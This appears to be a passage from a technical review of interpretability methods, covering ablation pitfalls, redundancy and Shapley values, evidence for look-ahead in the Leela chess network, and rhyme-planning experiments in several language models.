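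One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has an own contribution of about −0.2 and a $\gamma$ of about −0.7. In the intact model it contributes −0.9, so it works against the correct verdict. When the signal is removed (a dose of zero), it contributes −0.2. Researchers running an ablation study would interpret this rise of 0.7 as compensation, but the neuron has only stopped opposing the removed signal.

The distinction matters for a null result. Suppose part P adds 1 to the score of the right move, and compare two roles for a later part, Q:

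| Role of Q | Intact score | P removed | Q removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight that cancels 70% of P's output | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup that acts only when P is missing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

P's direct effect is 1 in both cases, but removing P lowers the score by much less. If Q is a counterweight, the score drops by 0.3, which accurately reflects P's net contribution. If Q is a backup, the score doesn't drop at all, which badly understates P's contribution. Removing both P and Q distinguishes the cases, because it does no more harm than removing P alone if Q is a pure counterweight, but much more if Q is a backup.

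The straight-line law does not cleanly separate backups from counterweights. A part with an own contribution of 0.7 and a $\gamma$ of −0.7 contributes nothing in the intact network and 0.7 once the core's signal is gone. It fits the law and counts as a counterweight, yet most people would call it a backup. Something like this may happen in GPT-2. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that removing one backup head lowered the log odds of the right name by 0.05 with the name movers in place and by 0.31 without them. Removing another raised the log odds by 0.36 with the name movers in place, but lowered them by 0.24 once the name movers were gone. Ahmad and colleagues class both heads as counterweights, although only the second lowered the odds of the right name in the intact model.

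The evidence for the law is fairly good within its range. Of 81 neurons and similar small parts that the core could influence in the four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio may not hold elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues picked parts whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. On GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all as counterweights. One had a slope seven times as steep as the next steepest.

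Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±½ reasonably well, but a curve through the same three points predicted them better, so the response is slightly nonlinear. It levels off beyond a dose of −1, which limits what the law can predict about zero ablation. Ahmad and colleagues also say they cannot rule out that some parts switch on only after an ablation.

None of these tasks involves planning. The model chooses between "true" and "false", or between two names already in the sentence, and the core's signal is a contrast between two values, while a route in Sokoban has many alternatives. A researcher could still run a similar test with two levels that differ in one wall, gradually shifting the suspected channels from their activations on one level to those on the other. A proportional response in the remaining channels would resemble the pattern in language models,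 while a sudden response partway through would suggest a true backup. For now, the account is a good reason to check whether other parts oppose the suspected one, but it is too early to assume that they do.

### Removing several parts together

Removing parts together is the most direct test for redundancy. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the GPT-2 experiment. Removing the three name movers lowered the log odds of the right name from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. The same test is relevant to Leela, where a second head partly backs up the first.

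However, removing two parts together can do more damage than the separate removals combined even when the parts are unrelated. Suppose two unrelated parts each add 2 to the log odds of success, and the intact network solves 99% of problems. Without one part it solves 93%, and without both it solves 64%. Each separate loss is 6 points, but the joint loss is 35. In log odds, the joint loss is the sum of the separate losses. The researcher should therefore report joint effects as changes in both success rate and log odds, and also remove the suspected planning part together with an equally important part that is not thought to be involved in planning.

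The larger difficulty is knowing which parts to remove together. With $n$ parts there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $2^n$ possible sets:

| Parts | Pairs | Triples | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 path channels (Sokoban) | 1,711 | 32,509 | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| 144 attention heads (GPT-2 small) | 10,296 | 487,344 | 2.2 × 10⁴³ |
| 360 attention heads (Leela) | 64,620 | 7,711,320 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰⁸ |

Testing every pair is feasible in a small network, but it would miss a function that three parts share. Sampling larger sets at random can also miss a lot. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that they thought explained the name task, then checked whether this group responded to further removals as the full model did. Removing heads at random or by whole classes produced only small mismatches. A greedy search, which chose heads one by one to make the mismatch as large as possible, found sets for which the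 mismatch reached 87% of the model's original log odds.

Choosing partners by what they appear to do is also unreliable. Four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of those four have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present.

Removing many parts at once avoids having to choose among them, but it brings back the problem of general damage. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues studied Mixtral, a language model with 256 "expert" modules that each process only some of the tokens. When they removed the 40 experts that contributed most to arithmetic, Mixtral's score on school mathematics problems fell from about 65% to zero. At least one of the most important experts contributed heavily to every task tested, so this result doesn't show that all 40 do mathematics.

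Removing more parts doesn't always do more damage. In GPT-2, Vaidyanathan and colleagues lowered the log odds of the right name by 4.75 when they removed the 26 heads, but by only 3.68 when they removed all 144. The other 118 heads raise the log odds by 1.44 when the 26 are in place and lower them by 1.08 when the 26 are gone. A heavily damaged network is therefore a poor guide to what its parts normally do. Removing a set of parts, like removing a single part, needs matched controls, in this case many random sets of the same size.

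### Searching for backups after the first removal

A cheaper approach is to remove the suspected part first and then look for parts that have become more important. Gong and colleagues measure how much the output changes when they remove a candidate $u$ from the intact model, and how much it changes when they remove $u$ from a model that already lacks the suspected set $P$. The score is the difference,

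$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect}(u \mid P \text{ removed}) - \text{effect}(u \mid P \text{ intact}).$$

A dormant backup scores high. An irrelevant part scores about zero, and so does a part that matters equally in both states. The test takes two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, so testing the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small takes 284 runs per batch of prompts.

With the three name movers removed, this score ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best standard score computed on the intact model did so 67% of the time. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant part can look identical in every measurement of single parts in the intact network, so some disadvantage of this kind is unavoidable.

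The method depends on removing the right set of heads first. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three, matched for depth and damage, the figure fell to 40%, below chance. A planning researcher who has found only one of two heads that normally share a function may therefore see no backup become active. The results were also much weaker on other behaviours. Across twelve further tests, the score's average rank correlation with an independent measure of repair was only 0.12.

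To test whether another part compensates for the removal, the researcher removes the suspected part but holds the other part at the output it had in the intact network. If performance falls further than it did without the hold, the other part's change was offsetting the loss. Holding the eight top-ranked heads in GPT-2 lowered the log odds by another 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. But this test cannot distinguish a backup from a counterweight. In the table for parts P and Q, holding Q at its intact output while removing P lowers the score by 1 whether Q is a backup or a counterweight.

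A part's direct effect is what it adds to the output before other parts can respond, and measuring it requires no search. If the direct effect is large but ablating the part causes only a small drop, that is a sign that other parts are compensating or cancelling. For planning, though, this measure will often be too narrow. A head that works out the third move of a combination probably influences the first move by passing information to later layers. Leela computes a move's score from two squares, so a head that writes only to other squares has no direct effect on that score, even if the network could not find the move without that head.

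### Shapley values for more than two parts

The Shapley value takes account of every combination. Let $V(T)$ be the network's performance when only the parts in set $T$ are in place. For each order $R$ in which a researcher could add the $n$ parts, let $T_i(R)$ be those added before part $i$. The value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_R \left[V(T_i(R) \cup \{i\}) - V(T_i(R))\right].$$

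The values sum to the difference in performance between the full network and one with every part removed. Interchangeable parts get equal values, and a part that doesn't change performance in any combination gets zero. In principle, this solves the problem of the two heads.

Most networks have too many orders for an exact calculation. Ten parts can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and the number of orders for Mixtral's 256 experts has 507 digits. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 of those orders, which took just under nine days on one graphics processor. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) reduces the computation by sampling further only for neurons whose place among the most important is still uncertain.

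Sampling doesn't solve the problem of general damage. In a random order, about half of the measurements are made with more than half of the parts missing. If the network can't play at all then, those measurements add little except noise. Shapley values can also hide the redundancy that motivated the calculation. Two heads that independently add 20 points each, taking accuracy from 50% to 70% to 90%, get the same values as the two interchangeable heads.

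A sensible compromise is to calculate exact values for a small group of suspected parts and leave the rest of the network intact. Ten heads have a manageable 1,024 combinations, and the network never loses more than ten heads at once. The researcher should also publish the effects of removing heads individually and together, so that readers can tell interchangeable heads from independent ones.

### How to report a null result

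The following procedure starts with the cheapest checks:

1. Report the range of drops that the data allow. In the earlier example of a network that loses 30 of 1,000 puzzles and gains 30 others, the estimated drop is zero with a 95% margin of about 1.5 points. A look-ahead effect of one point could still be there.
2. Confirm that the ablation removed something. A simple readout that could find the future move in the part's activations should no longer find it there. The same code should also cause a clear drop when applied to a part that the network certainly needs, such as the next-action channels in Sokoban.
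3. Report the log odds of the correct move as well as accuracy. If they fall while accuracy stays the same, the part was contributing.
4. With the part removed, measure the effect of every other part again and list those whose effect has grown most. In a transformer, hold the normalization at its intact values while doing this.
5. On new problems, remove the part together with the leading candidates. Compare the result with joint removals of the same size elsewhere, and calculate $S$ for the whole set. A clear selective effect would mean that the first null result came from redundancy.
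6. Match the conclusion to the tests. After the first three, the researcher can say that the network doesn't need this part on these problems while the rest of the network is intact. If the joint removal also does no more damage than its controls, the same applies to the whole set. Calling the part idle would require ruling out the combinations that nobody has tested, so the report should list the ones that were.

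## Judging the evidence for look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner and colleagues' study of Leela uses many of the safeguards discussed so far, including problems filtered for difficulty, ablations as small as a single number and several controls. The study also began with a specific prediction. Leela's score for a move depends on the squares where the move starts and lands, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela would also represent future moves on their own squares. If Leela looks ahead, disturbing its activations on the landing square of a later move should change what it plays now.

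### Choosing the puzzles and the altered boards

They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the player solving the puzzle makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

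To remove easy puzzles, Jenner and colleagues used Little Demon 2, a chess network with only 390,000 parameters. They dropped every puzzle in which it gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10%. (Both follow-up studies put this limit at 5%.) To make the line predictable, they also required a probability of at least 50% from Leela for each of the player's moves and from Little Demon 2 for the opponent's reply. About 22,500 puzzles remained. They set these thresholds after looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them to the later results.

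Activation patching needs a second board for each puzzle. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They kept boards on which Leela's probability for the winning move fell below 10%, while the weak network's log odds for it fell by no more than 0.2. They discarded boards that clearly improved the player's position, because Leela's probability for the winning move might have fallen only because a better move had become available. Of the remaining boards, they used the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

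Altering the board therefore changes Leela's output substantially but barely changes the weak network's. This makes crude heuristics, such as avoiding a landing square that an enemy pawn now attacks, an unlikely explanation. More elaborate heuristics are still possible, because Leela has about 280 times as many parameters in which to store them.

### Patching one square at a time

In layer 10, replacing the activations at the third move's landing square with those from the altered board lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. That effect averaged 0.55. This is a strict control because it compares a square chosen in advance with whichever of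 the 61 turned out to have the largest effect.

The experiment used only altered boards that made Leela abandon the winning move. Some squares had to carry that change from the input to the output, so the selection guaranteed a large effect somewhere. But it did not determine that the third move's landing square would be one of those squares.

They also trained a simple readout to find that square. Let $h_y$ be the activations at square $y$ and $t_1$ the first move's landing square. The readout gives each square a probability of being the third move's landing square $t_3$:

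$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) \propto \exp\left(h_y^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1}\right),$$

where $U$ and $V$ are small learned matrices. It was right in 92% of puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of readout on a network with random weights. Leela's activations therefore contain information about the third move. The figure applies only to puzzles with a forced line that Leela solves, where the third move is unusually predictable.

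### Cutting a single attention entry

If information about the third move affects the first, some part of the network must carry it between the two moves' landing squares. Patching head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other attention head. Of this head's 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention entries, the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's was the largest in 29.8% of puzzles.

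Jenner and colleagues set this one entry in L12H12 to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention entries in Leela, and left the rest of the network alone. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries in L12H12 together generally had a much smaller effect.

Distribution shift is a weak explanation for this result. A square's 64 attention weights normally sum to one, so most of them are small and a weight near zero is not unusual. The control also made a far larger change to the same head but did less damage. If the ablation had only disrupted the network in a general way, the larger change would have done more damage.

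In almost 90% of puzzles, however, this ablation lowered the log odds by less than 1.5. Leela may not look ahead on those puzzles, or the information may travel by other routes. Ablating one entry can't distinguish these two explanations.

### The piece-movement heads

L12H12 seems to bring information back from a later move to the present one. Jenner and colleagues also looked for heads that compute the consequences of the later move. By inspecting attention patterns, they found 22 heads that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves.

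They then blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads that match the piece making that move. When a rook was going to h4, for example, they zeroed the entries in all the rook heads through which other squares read from h4. They kept the entry connecting h4 with the rook's current square so that the network could still represent the move itself. They used only puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move, where the move still has consequences to work out.

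The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Two controls had little effect:

- Cutting information from the same square in heads for other pieces. This makes it unlikely that Leela simply needs every kind of information from that square.
- Cutting information from a random square in the matching heads. This makes it unlikely that any disturbance to, say, the rook heads would have done the same damage.

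The controls are well chosen because each changes one feature of the ablation and keeps the other. The wrong-piece control is also reasonably matched in size, since each type of piece has a similar number of heads. The random-square control is weaker because most squares have little to do with the tactic, while the third move's landing square is often next to the enemy king or occupied by a valuable piece. A fairer control would be the landing square of a tempting move that doesn't work, because that square should matter to a player who judges the position without looking ahead.

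### What the controls leave open

The main remaining rival explanation is that Leela recognizes whole combinations, an objection a reader raised in a comment on the post announcing Jenner and colleagues' results. Leela might have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. These are all features of the current board, so a network could detect them without stepping through the position after each move. It would still need information from h4, and would need it through the rook heads.

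None of the controls rules this out, but the wrong-piece control shows that the pattern would have to involve the right piece as well as the right square. The altered boards show that it would also have to be detailed enough to change when one piece moves, even if that move barely affects a smaller network's output.

The disagreement is partly about what "look-ahead" means, because a pattern that includes the rook's route to h4 may already count in the weakest sense. The more interesting question is whether Leela works out the line or recognizes it. Positions unlike any in its training games, such as ones with four knights on one side, could help answer this. Stored patterns should fail there more often than a general procedure for following moves. Cutting the L12H12 entry should matter mainly in the unusual positions that Leela still solves.

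The choice of puzzles also limits the conclusion. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent takes a piece the player has sacrificed. This was true of only 47% of the puzzles in the original collection. The filter probably caused the difference, because the weak network is bad at finding sacrifices.

When Jenner and colleagues separately analysed the 17% of puzzles in which the opponent does not capture the piece that has just moved, nearly all the effects were weaker. The result for L12H12 reversed, as zeroing the other 4,095 entries did more damage than zeroing the single one. The researchers also checked whether the head was instead sending information to the landing square of the opponent's reply, but cutting that entry had an even smaller effect. The evidence that L12H12 carries look-ahead information therefore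 comes almost entirely from lines in which the opponent does make that capture, which is too narrow a basis for treating the head as Leela's general mechanism for looking ahead.

Finally, these experiments follow only the best line. Jenner points out in the post that Leela might examine one promising line and, if it fails, fall back on some safe move without examining that move, which would be look-ahead without search. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela does sometimes compare several lines, but the evidence was anecdotal.

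### Longer lines and competing moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to lines of five and seven moves. Cruz sorted the puzzles by the squares on which the moves land, labeling each move with a digit and using the same digit for moves that land on the same square. In a 112 puzzle, the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved, and the player then moves to a different square. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares.

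Patching L12H12 lowered the log odds by an average of 0.73 in the 112 group of puzzles, the largest drop for any head in any group of three-move puzzles. No single head had a strong effect in the 122 and 123 groups. These results support the narrower reading of L12H12 and suggest that Leela uses different or more widely spread parts of the network for other kinds of line. Cruz also found that L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more when it doesn't. A third head, L13H3, has a similar but smaller role in some of the longer lines.

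In five-move puzzles, L12H12 sometimes carries information directly from the square where the fifth move lands to the square where the first move lands. It does so most clearly when the fourth move captures the piece that the player moved on the third. The head seems to respond to the same sequence of sacrifice, capture and follow-up whether it comes now or two moves later. This is somewhat at odds with the idea that the network memorized combinations, because it would need to store a separate one for each delay. But the pattern has exceptions, and Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The seventh move is close to the limit of how far Leela looks ahead, since a readout identified that move only slightly better in Leela than in a random network.

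Cruz also tested whether Leela considers more than one line. The test used only puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and was confident about how both lines would continue. The two first moves and the two third moves also had to land on four different squares. Of about four million puzzles, 609 qualified.

When two lines had competing first moves, patching the landing square of either line's third move often raised the log odds of the other line's first move. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers both lines.

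The result is suggestive, but part of it follows from the way networks turn scores into probabilities. If A and B are the only serious candidates, with scores $a$ and $b$, then

$$\log\frac{p_A}{1 - p_A} = a - b.$$

Lowering $b$ by 0.5 raises the log odds of A by 0.5, even if the network's evaluation of A has not changed. The experiment therefore shows that information about each line's third move supports that line's first move, and that Leela can hold this information for both lines at once. Two separate pattern detectors would also have these properties.

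A search program may also score its candidates separately and compare them only at the end, so the result is consistent with search. But there is no evidence yet that each score reflects how well its line turns out. A researcher could test this by changing the board so that line B runs as before but ends in a worse position, for instance by adding a defender that matters only after the third move. If Leela evaluates the line, $b$ should fall, and the worse the final position, the further it should fall. The test would also need more data, because the four groups that Cruz plots range from 36 to 111 puzzles.

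### Solutions that Leela finds and then discards

All of these experiments used puzzles that Leela solves or nearly solves, whereas Sandmann and colleagues studied its failures. To see which move Leela favours partway through its computation, they set the outputs of all later layers to zero, kept the normalization steps, and passed the result to the part of the network that scores moves. This readout is itself a zero ablation, but it produces sensible moves. In a tournament between the readouts, playing strength rose from 609 Elo after the first layer to 1,670 after the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network.

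In 8,648 difficult puzzles, called forgotten puzzles, the winning move ranks first at some earlier layer of Leela but not in the final output. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them. Leela usually plays a quiet move instead.

The winning move could have ranked first at an earlier layer by luck, especially as each puzzle has many layers to check. So Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The results were similar, though the effects were somewhat smaller. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers, and a readout identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 61.6% of the puzzles, zeroing the single entry in L12H12 had a larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together.

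They then asked how often the earlier solution depends on that entry. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's landing square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. This left 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move ranked first at the second-to-last layer. They cut the entry and read out the move at that layer again:

| Entries set to zero | Winning move no longer first | Log odds fall by more than 1 |
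|---|---|---|
| Third move to first move, in L12H12 | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All 4,095 others in L12H12 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| The largest other entry in L12H12 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Third move to first move, in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| The largest other entry in each of the two heads | 7.5% | 1.7% |

The controls are better than those in the original study because they include a cut of one entry as well as a cut of thousands. They also show that even an irrelevant cut could displace the winning move, which had a median probability of only 0.39 at this layer and so was often barely ahead. The 29.9% should therefore not all be attributed to the targeted cut. Subtracting the single-entry control leaves about 24 percentage points for L12H12 and 37 for the two heads together.

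Sandmann and colleagues call their rates lower bounds on how often the solution needs look-ahead, since information can also reach the first move's square by other routes. That is reasonable for the excess over the controls, provided the entries carry look-ahead information. The test for the presence of look-ahead doesn't establish that they do, because it compares the third move's landing square with random squares and so has the same weakness as the earlier random-square control.

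The paper describes L13H3 as partly backing up L12H12. The rise from 29.9% to 44.4% fits this, but it would also occur if both heads always contributed. As with other cases of self-repair, ablating L13H3 alone would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Why Leela plays the wrong move

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranks first after the last attention layer, when only one MLP layer remains. In these puzzles, the move loses first place after squares can no longer exchange information, which makes a late failure of look-ahead unlikely.

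Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They used the evaluation terms of an older chess program, Stockfish 8, to measure how moves change the safety of each king and the threats on each side. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that reduce the opponent's threats. To counteract this, the researchers added a fixed vector to the activations at every square:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, n\, \hat{v}.$$

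Here $\hat{v}$ is the direction that most increases the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, $n$ is the average length of the activations at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = -0.5$ at the second-to-last layer, Leela solved 71.7% of 8,595 forgotten puzzles that were not used to choose the setting. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

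This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that look-ahead had found the solutions. Most of these puzzles call for a sacrifice, so a push towards aggressive moves might produce the right answer without calculation. With the same intervention, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at any layer, which suggests that the intervention does more than restore discarded solutions.

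Sandmann and colleagues tested part of this objection. Steering tended to work better with evaluation terms that were better at picking out captures, checks and sacrifices, but three of the four safety terms worked better than this relationship predicts. In another test, steering at a very early layer barely changed the readouts in the middle of the network, and about three quarters of the gain appeared in the last layer. This fits the idea that steering weakens a late override instead of creating a new solution.

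Leela's estimate of its winning chances complicates the claim that it had solved the puzzles internally. It computes this estimate from the same layers as its move. The estimate averaged 63.0% on solved puzzles but only 21.6% on forgotten ones, where it rose to 75.6% after the winning move. The low figure may reflect the moves Leela would play, since it gives the winning move a probability of only about 17%. Averaging its estimates after every legal move, weighted by how likely it is to play each one, gives 23.0%, close to the original 21.6%. Even so, whatever Leela computes about the winning line does not give it a high estimate of its chances in the puzzle position.

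The training objective doesn't explain the failures either. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets on each forgotten puzzle. It preferred the winning move in 99.4% of them, so training would have favoured that move if these positions had come up.

### Why the final move is a poor measure

Leela plays a wrong move on every forgotten puzzle, so no ablation can lower its accuracy there, and a researcher who scored only its final moves would miss look-ahead on these puzzles. Yet ablating one attention entry lowers the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of them. In one puzzle, the winning move's probability falls from 5.8% to 1.0%, and Leela plays a wrong move both before and after the ablation.

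An ablation can also affect puzzles that Leela solves without changing its accuracy. Leela gives the winning move a median probability of 79.5% on these puzzles. A loss of 1.5 in log odds would reduce that to about 46%, which may still be higher than the probability of any other move.

Judging by the final move can also credit the wrong part of the network with look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues took Leela's move from the second-to-last layer, in effect removing the last one. Accuracy fell from 100% to 76.7% on solved puzzles, which seem to require foresight, but rose from zero to 43.7% on forgotten puzzles. The selection of the puzzles fixed the direction of both changes, but their size shows that the last layer often decides between moves that earlier layers have already proposed. The drop on solved puzzles is therefore not enough to show that the last layer looks ahead.

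The log odds of the winning move can show effects of an ablation that don't change the network's final move. It also helps to measure the log odds at the layer just after the suspected information arrives, as well as in the final output. For L12H12, that means reading out the move soon after layer 12, before the last layer can override it. The ablation needs controls at the same layer, because the readouts there can change for reasons unrelated to look-ahead.

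## Judging the evidence for planning ahead in language models

A model that plans a rhyme, instead of improvising it near the end of the line, should represent the ending before it starts the second line of a couplet. That representation should also affect the words before the rhyme, so that they lead naturally to it. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls forming the representation "forward planning" and using it to write the earlier words "backward planning".

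### Replacing the planned word in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues analysed Haiku with a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and breaks the output of the MLP layers into features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break after "grab it". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku tended to end the next line with "habit" and changed the rest of the line to suit. "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" became "His hunger was a powerful habit".

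In another test, they suppressed both sets of features and added a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, at one position of the prompt at a time. The last word changed only when they added the feature at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's "gentle light", Haiku originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

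As with the edited channels in Sokoban, general damage is a poor explanation for these results. But injection shows only that a feature *can* control the line. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the injected feature overrode the rhyme and may have been much stronger than anything Haiku normally produces there. Suppression is better evidence that Haiku uses such features on its own. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan ahead.

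The results support look-ahead, since a later word affects the words before it. Having two candidate words resembles the first stage of a search, but the experiments don't show that Haiku compares the lines those words would lead to.

### Information at the line break that most models ignore

Ma and Rui tested 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear readouts on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest model of each family, a readout at the line break predicted that word clearly better than one at the first token of the second line, although that token is closer to the rhyme. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the readout at the line break had no clear advantage.

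To find out whether the models use this information, they wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They replaced the activations at one position with those from the other prompt and counted how often the completion took the other prompt's rhyme. These are the results of replacing all layers at once, with 100 completions for each figure:

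| Model | New rhyme after patching the first line's last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching the line break had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B. In the other large models, the readouts found information that seemed to have no influence on the rhyme, much like the directions that probes found in the HRM. Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed where the effect shifts from the last word to the line break. Patching the last word was highly effective up to about layer 30. Its effect then dropped sharply, while the effect of patching the line break rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33.

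Ma and Rui traced this handoff to attention heads at the line break that read the last word. Patching single heads had no measurable effect and patching the top three together had almost none, but patching the top five shifted the rhyme in 46% of completions. In a stricter version, they changed only the last word, recorded what the five heads then sent to the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This shifted the rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the 63% peak. Random sets of heads had no effect.

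The 90% figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. It measures how well these heads can bring a *new* rhyme to the line break. Gemma might still rhyme if a researcher removed all five heads, because it can also attend directly to the first line's last word while writing the second line.

### A more positive conclusion from 23 models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that implicit planning is universal among them. Their intervention was steering, as in the experiments on Leela, but at only one position. To change a rhyme from "-ain" to "-ick", for instance, they averaged the activations over 85 first lines of each kind and applied

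$$h' = h + 1.5\,(\bar{h}_{\text{ick}} - \bar{h}_{\text{ain}}).$$

The measure of forward planning was how often the second line ended in the new rhyme after steering. In most models, this happened about as often as the unsteered model rhymed correctly.

Their measure of backward planning is more original. They took a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed its last word and the whole first line, and asked the model to finish what remained. If the middle words had been leading up to an "-ick" rhyme, the model should produce one more often than chance, even without the first line to rhyme with. All 23 models did so. For most models, the rate was similar for lines written under steering, so steering seems to have changed the middle words as well as the ending.

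### What the two studies disagree about

Both groups tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, so the choice of models doesn't explain why Maar and colleagues found planning everywhere while Ma and Rui found a causally active planning site in only one of 14 models. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B, and Ma and Rui did not test Gemma-2-9B.

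The choice of intervention doesn't explain the difference in results either. Ma and Rui repeated their experiment with steering, using the same multiplier of 1.5. Steering at the line break produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of completions in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

The disagreement is mainly about definitions. Maar and colleagues count a model as planning forward if steering at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme. Steering had this effect in every model they tested. Ma and Rui interpret the same kind of effect as the model simply responding to the rhyme word in its prompt.

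On this point, Ma and Rui are more convincing. Steering at the last word may do little more than imitate rewriting the first line to end in "sick" instead of "pain", which would change the rhyme even in a model that picks its rhymes at the last moment. But a model could store a planned word somewhere other than the line break. If it settled on "rabbit" while processing "grab it" and kept that choice there, patching the line break would miss it.

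The case for planning in all 23 models therefore depends on the middle words. These could make the right rhyme more likely without any planning, because a first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about stars, which is likely to end in "light" or "bright" anyway. Averaging over many lines doesn't fully solve this, since words in the same rhyme family can share a topic. Ma and Rui's pairs would make a good control, because "fright" and "fear" have similar meanings but different rhymes. If steering between them still changed the middle words to suit the new rhyme, topic would be a much weaker explanation.

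It is also somewhat unclear what the models represent in advance. Maar and colleagues found that steering towards a specific word, "night" or "light", changed its probability by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B. Steering towards a rhyme family worked better. These models may mostly store the sound that the ending must have, which they could copy from the first line, rather than a chosen word like Haiku's "rabbit".

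### How far ahead the models look

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard. A representation counts as planning only if it both causes the model to produce a specific later word or concept and causes it to write a context that suits that word or concept. Their example is a model that represents "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas". The representation may cause the model to write "Austin" two words later, but the model would have written "is" first regardless.

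Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on couplets, using features from transcoders. When they suppressed the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and boosted those of another rhyme, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the middle words written under this intervention didn't make the new rhyme more likely. With the intervention still running, the models were about as likely to end the original line with the new rhyme as the line they had written under the intervention. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan forward but not backward.

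This seems to contradict the result for middle words in Maar and colleagues' study, which included Qwen3 models. The results probably differ because the studies measured the effect of the middle words differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the middle words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, so only the middle words could help the model reach the rhyme. Their test is more sensitive, but it doesn't show whether the line began to lead towards the rhyme six words before the end or only one.

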